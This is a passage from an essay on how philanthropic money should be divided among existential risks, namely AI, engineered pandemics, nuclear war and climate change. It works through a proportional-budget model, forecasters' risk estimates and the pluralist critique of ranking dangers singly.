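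Halstead has the better case on direct extinction. Average temperatures have been more than 17 °C higher several times in the past without triggering runaway warming that killed all life, and recoverable fossil fuels are probably too limited to cause such warming now. His estimate for indirect effects is much less secure, and he admitted that hardly any research existed on many of the things he had to estimate. A critic in the forum discussion *Climate change* made a related objection to other low estimates, arguing that the UN's climate panel had considered unknown errors in its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but not necessarily in its estimates of every kind of damage.

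Neither side's argument implies that climate change as a whole receives too little money from the field. Halstead put total spending on climate change at about $1 trillion a year. He wanted other global catastrophic risks to receive comparable attention without reducing work on climate, and had helped set up a climate fund. Kemp and colleagues asked mainly for research on the worst cases, including a special report from the UN panel. This research would cost a tiny fraction of existing climate budgets, so a funder could agree with Halstead about priorities and still pay for some of it.

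### How an ideal budget would divide the money

A simple model shows why people with the same estimates of risk can disagree about grants. Suppose every doubling of spending on a danger removes the same share of it. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. For a danger with probability p and total spending x:

risk removed = k × p × ln(x)

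risk removed by the next dollar = k × p ÷ x

Here k is tractability. If k is the same for every danger, the best budget makes p ÷ x equal across dangers, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would do more good. Total spending on each danger should therefore be proportional to its risk.

Ord gave AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe and engineered pandemics 1 in 30, so under the model, funders should spend $3 on AI for every $1 on pandemics. The ratio was about 12 to 1 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants and about 5 to 1 in Coefficient Giving's, so both look too heavily weighted towards AI.

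But the rule applies to everybody's spending, not just one fund's. Together, the two funders gave about $380 million to AI in 2025 and $68 million to biosecurity. At a ratio of 3 to 1, pandemics would have received about $127 million, or $59 million more than they did. That gap is only 0.2% of what the US government spends on biodefence. Under the rule, the next dollar should go to AI if more than 0.2% of the government's money helps against the worst pandemics, and to biosecurity if less does. The threshold rises as AI budgets grow. With $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity in 2026, it would be about 0.7%.

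The ratio of a small fund's AI grants to its biosecurity grants can therefore be a poor guide to whether it chose well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent roughly $32 million on the two subjects, all of which should have gone to biosecurity if biosecurity was short the whole $59 million, or to AI if government spending already filled that gap.

Tractability can change the recommended ratio just as much. If extra money were twice as effective against AI risk as against pandemics, the ratio would double to 6 to 1. The money would have to be four times as effective to justify 12 to 1. Nobody has measured how effective extra money would be against either danger.

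Urgency might also justify a ratio of 12 to 1. Suppose 80% of this century's AI risk falls in the next 20 years, while the risk from pandemics is spread evenly over 100. Ord's figures then imply a risk over those 20 years of 8% from AI and 0.67% from pandemics. This argument assumes that today's grants do little good after 20 years. It is weaker for work with lasting benefits, such as training scientists or designing better respirators, and for anyone who expects powerful AI to arrive late.

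The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI much less dangerous than Ord did, but their figures can support an even more lopsided budget:

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | AI to pandemics | AI to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe in 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 38 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
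| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 1.9 |

The 38 to 1 ratio deserves little confidence because the tournament's participants never debated engineered pathogens. How a donor should divide money among these risks also depends heavily on the kind of disaster the donor wants to prevent. Based on the figures in the last row, a donor concerned with any event that kills a tenth of humanity should spend nearly twice as much on nuclear war as on AI.

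Whether nuclear war is neglected again depends on whose spending is counted. If AI receives $380 million, Ord's figures imply only $3.8 million for nuclear war, much less than private donors already give. The superforecasters' figures imply $74 million to prevent extinction, which is more than private donors give, or over $700 million to prevent a catastrophe. But if governments really spend at least $1 billion a year on reducing the risk, total spending already exceeds all three amounts.

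The answer is clearest for climate change. For $9 billion of climate philanthropy and $380 million for AI to be in proportion to the risks, climate change would have to be about 24 times as dangerous as AI. Ord estimated that it was a hundred times less dangerous. Even if his estimate were far off, climate change would not be a good choice for a donor who accepted the model and cared only about existential risk.

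The model may not hold for fields with very little funding. A laboratory or a treaty campaign may achieve nothing until it can hire a full team, and then make a lot of progress at once.

### AI as a cause of other disasters, and as a cure

Some people argue that AI deserves a large share of existential-risk research because it affects every other danger. It might help someone design a pathogen, or help a government find a rival's hidden missiles and so tempt it to strike first. It might also help people develop vaccines or clean energy. In 2002 Bostrom already hoped that superintelligence would speed up defences against nanotechnology. If these effects are large, work that makes AI safer reduces more risk than the AI entry in Ord's table suggests.

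The argument about misuse can also support spending on the other dangers. An AI company can train its model to refuse to help with a virus, but an attacker may find another model that will. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop the attacker whichever model they used. Coefficient Giving used similar reasoning in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals. Longview's nuclear fund also now gives particular attention to how AI affects nuclear weapons.

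Hopes that AI will solve the other problems depend on when it arrives and whether people can control it. Ord's median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038. If his 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is spread evenly, the chance of such a war in the twelve years before 2038 is about 0.6%. That risk is small, but no future AI could undo the war. Someone who thinks AI may itself destroy humanity also can't count on it to solve the other problems.

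Preventing nuclear war may also reduce the risk from AI. Toma reports an argument by Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, that leaders who had lived through a nuclear war would do almost anything to feel safe. They might rely on AI systems before anyone knew how to control them, or build far more intrusive surveillance.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, objected that this would draw the limited attention of governments and researchers away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They considered extinction by a superintelligent machine very unlikely, because such a machine would need people to run its power stations and make its chips. They expected clear warning signs before that changed, such as factories and supply chains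 that ran without people.

Richards and colleagues' point about limited attention is reasonable, but spending figures from outside existential-risk research give it little support. Philanthropists still give much more to climate work than to AI safety, and nuclear philanthropy shrank for reasons unrelated to AI. Within the field, however, ALLFED lost money because a donor turned to AI. Richards and colleagues also supported some research on extreme AI risks, so they disagreed with the field more about how much of this work to do than about whether to do it.

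### The case against ranking dangers singly

Kemp and colleagues reject part of the method behind all these comparisons. They argue that a disaster depends on who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how people respond, as well as on the event that starts it. A heatwave does more harm after a cyclone has destroyed the power supply, and a ban on food exports can turn one country's bad harvest into another's famine.

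Suppose a severe pandemic and a worldwide harvest failure each have an independent 10% chance of happening in a given decade. Society can survive either alone but not both, so the chance of collapse is 1%. Preventing either one would remove the whole 1%, but a table that gave each danger its own share of the risk would have to divide that 1% between them.

Pluralists want the field to study many dangers and their connections, so they favour measures that help in several kinds of disaster. Emergency food, for example, could save lives after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a run of failed harvests. Funders who assess each danger separately may undervalue such work because each assessment includes only part of the benefit.

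Halstead replied that the same argument would apply to too many other problems. If climate change deserves a high ranking because it might cause a chain of other problems, then antimicrobial resistance, badly priced water and poor housing policy might deserve one too. If each of these added a sizeable existential risk, human survival so far would seem very unlikely. He also expected the dangers with the largest direct effects to have the largest indirect effects, so counting both would usually leave AI and engineered pandemics ahead.

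His first point is a good reason not to give every social problem a large extinction risk. It doesn't address the two-disaster example, where both entries can be small and the connection between them still matters. His second point is a guess. Nuclear war has a fairly small direct extinction risk in Ord's table, but Ord thought that removing the chance of war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth.

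The pluralists haven't shown how to divide a budget either. Kemp and colleagues proposed models of connected crises and tests against standard disaster scenarios, but a funder still has to decide what the next dollar should pay for. Their argument is a stronger reason to reserve some money for work on several risks at once than to prefer climate change or nuclear war to AI.

### Calls for more money in 2025 and 2026

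Many who took a public position in 2025 and 2026 thought their own subject needed more funding, and they often had good evidence. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that AI safety and security needed more funders, even as its own AI spending grew. Jehn and colleagues wanted more research on subjects other than AI, without cuts to AI research. 80,000 Hours turned most of its effort to AI while admitting that this would leave other causes more neglected.

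These views are compatible if the money comes from new donors. Someone can believe that the world spends too little on both AI safety and preventing engineered pandemics, compared with what it spends on consumer goods or weapons. The views conflict when a donor has a fixed budget or a foundation's staff have time to assess only one set of grants.

Nuclear specialists are now asking some of the same donors for money. When Carnegie launched its consortium, its president, Louise Richardson, said she hoped to attract people who wanted to reduce existential threats and the risks of new technologies, as well as traditional supporters of peace work. Carnegie had become the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security and had granted more than $160 million over four decades. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that amount to AI in August 2026 alone.
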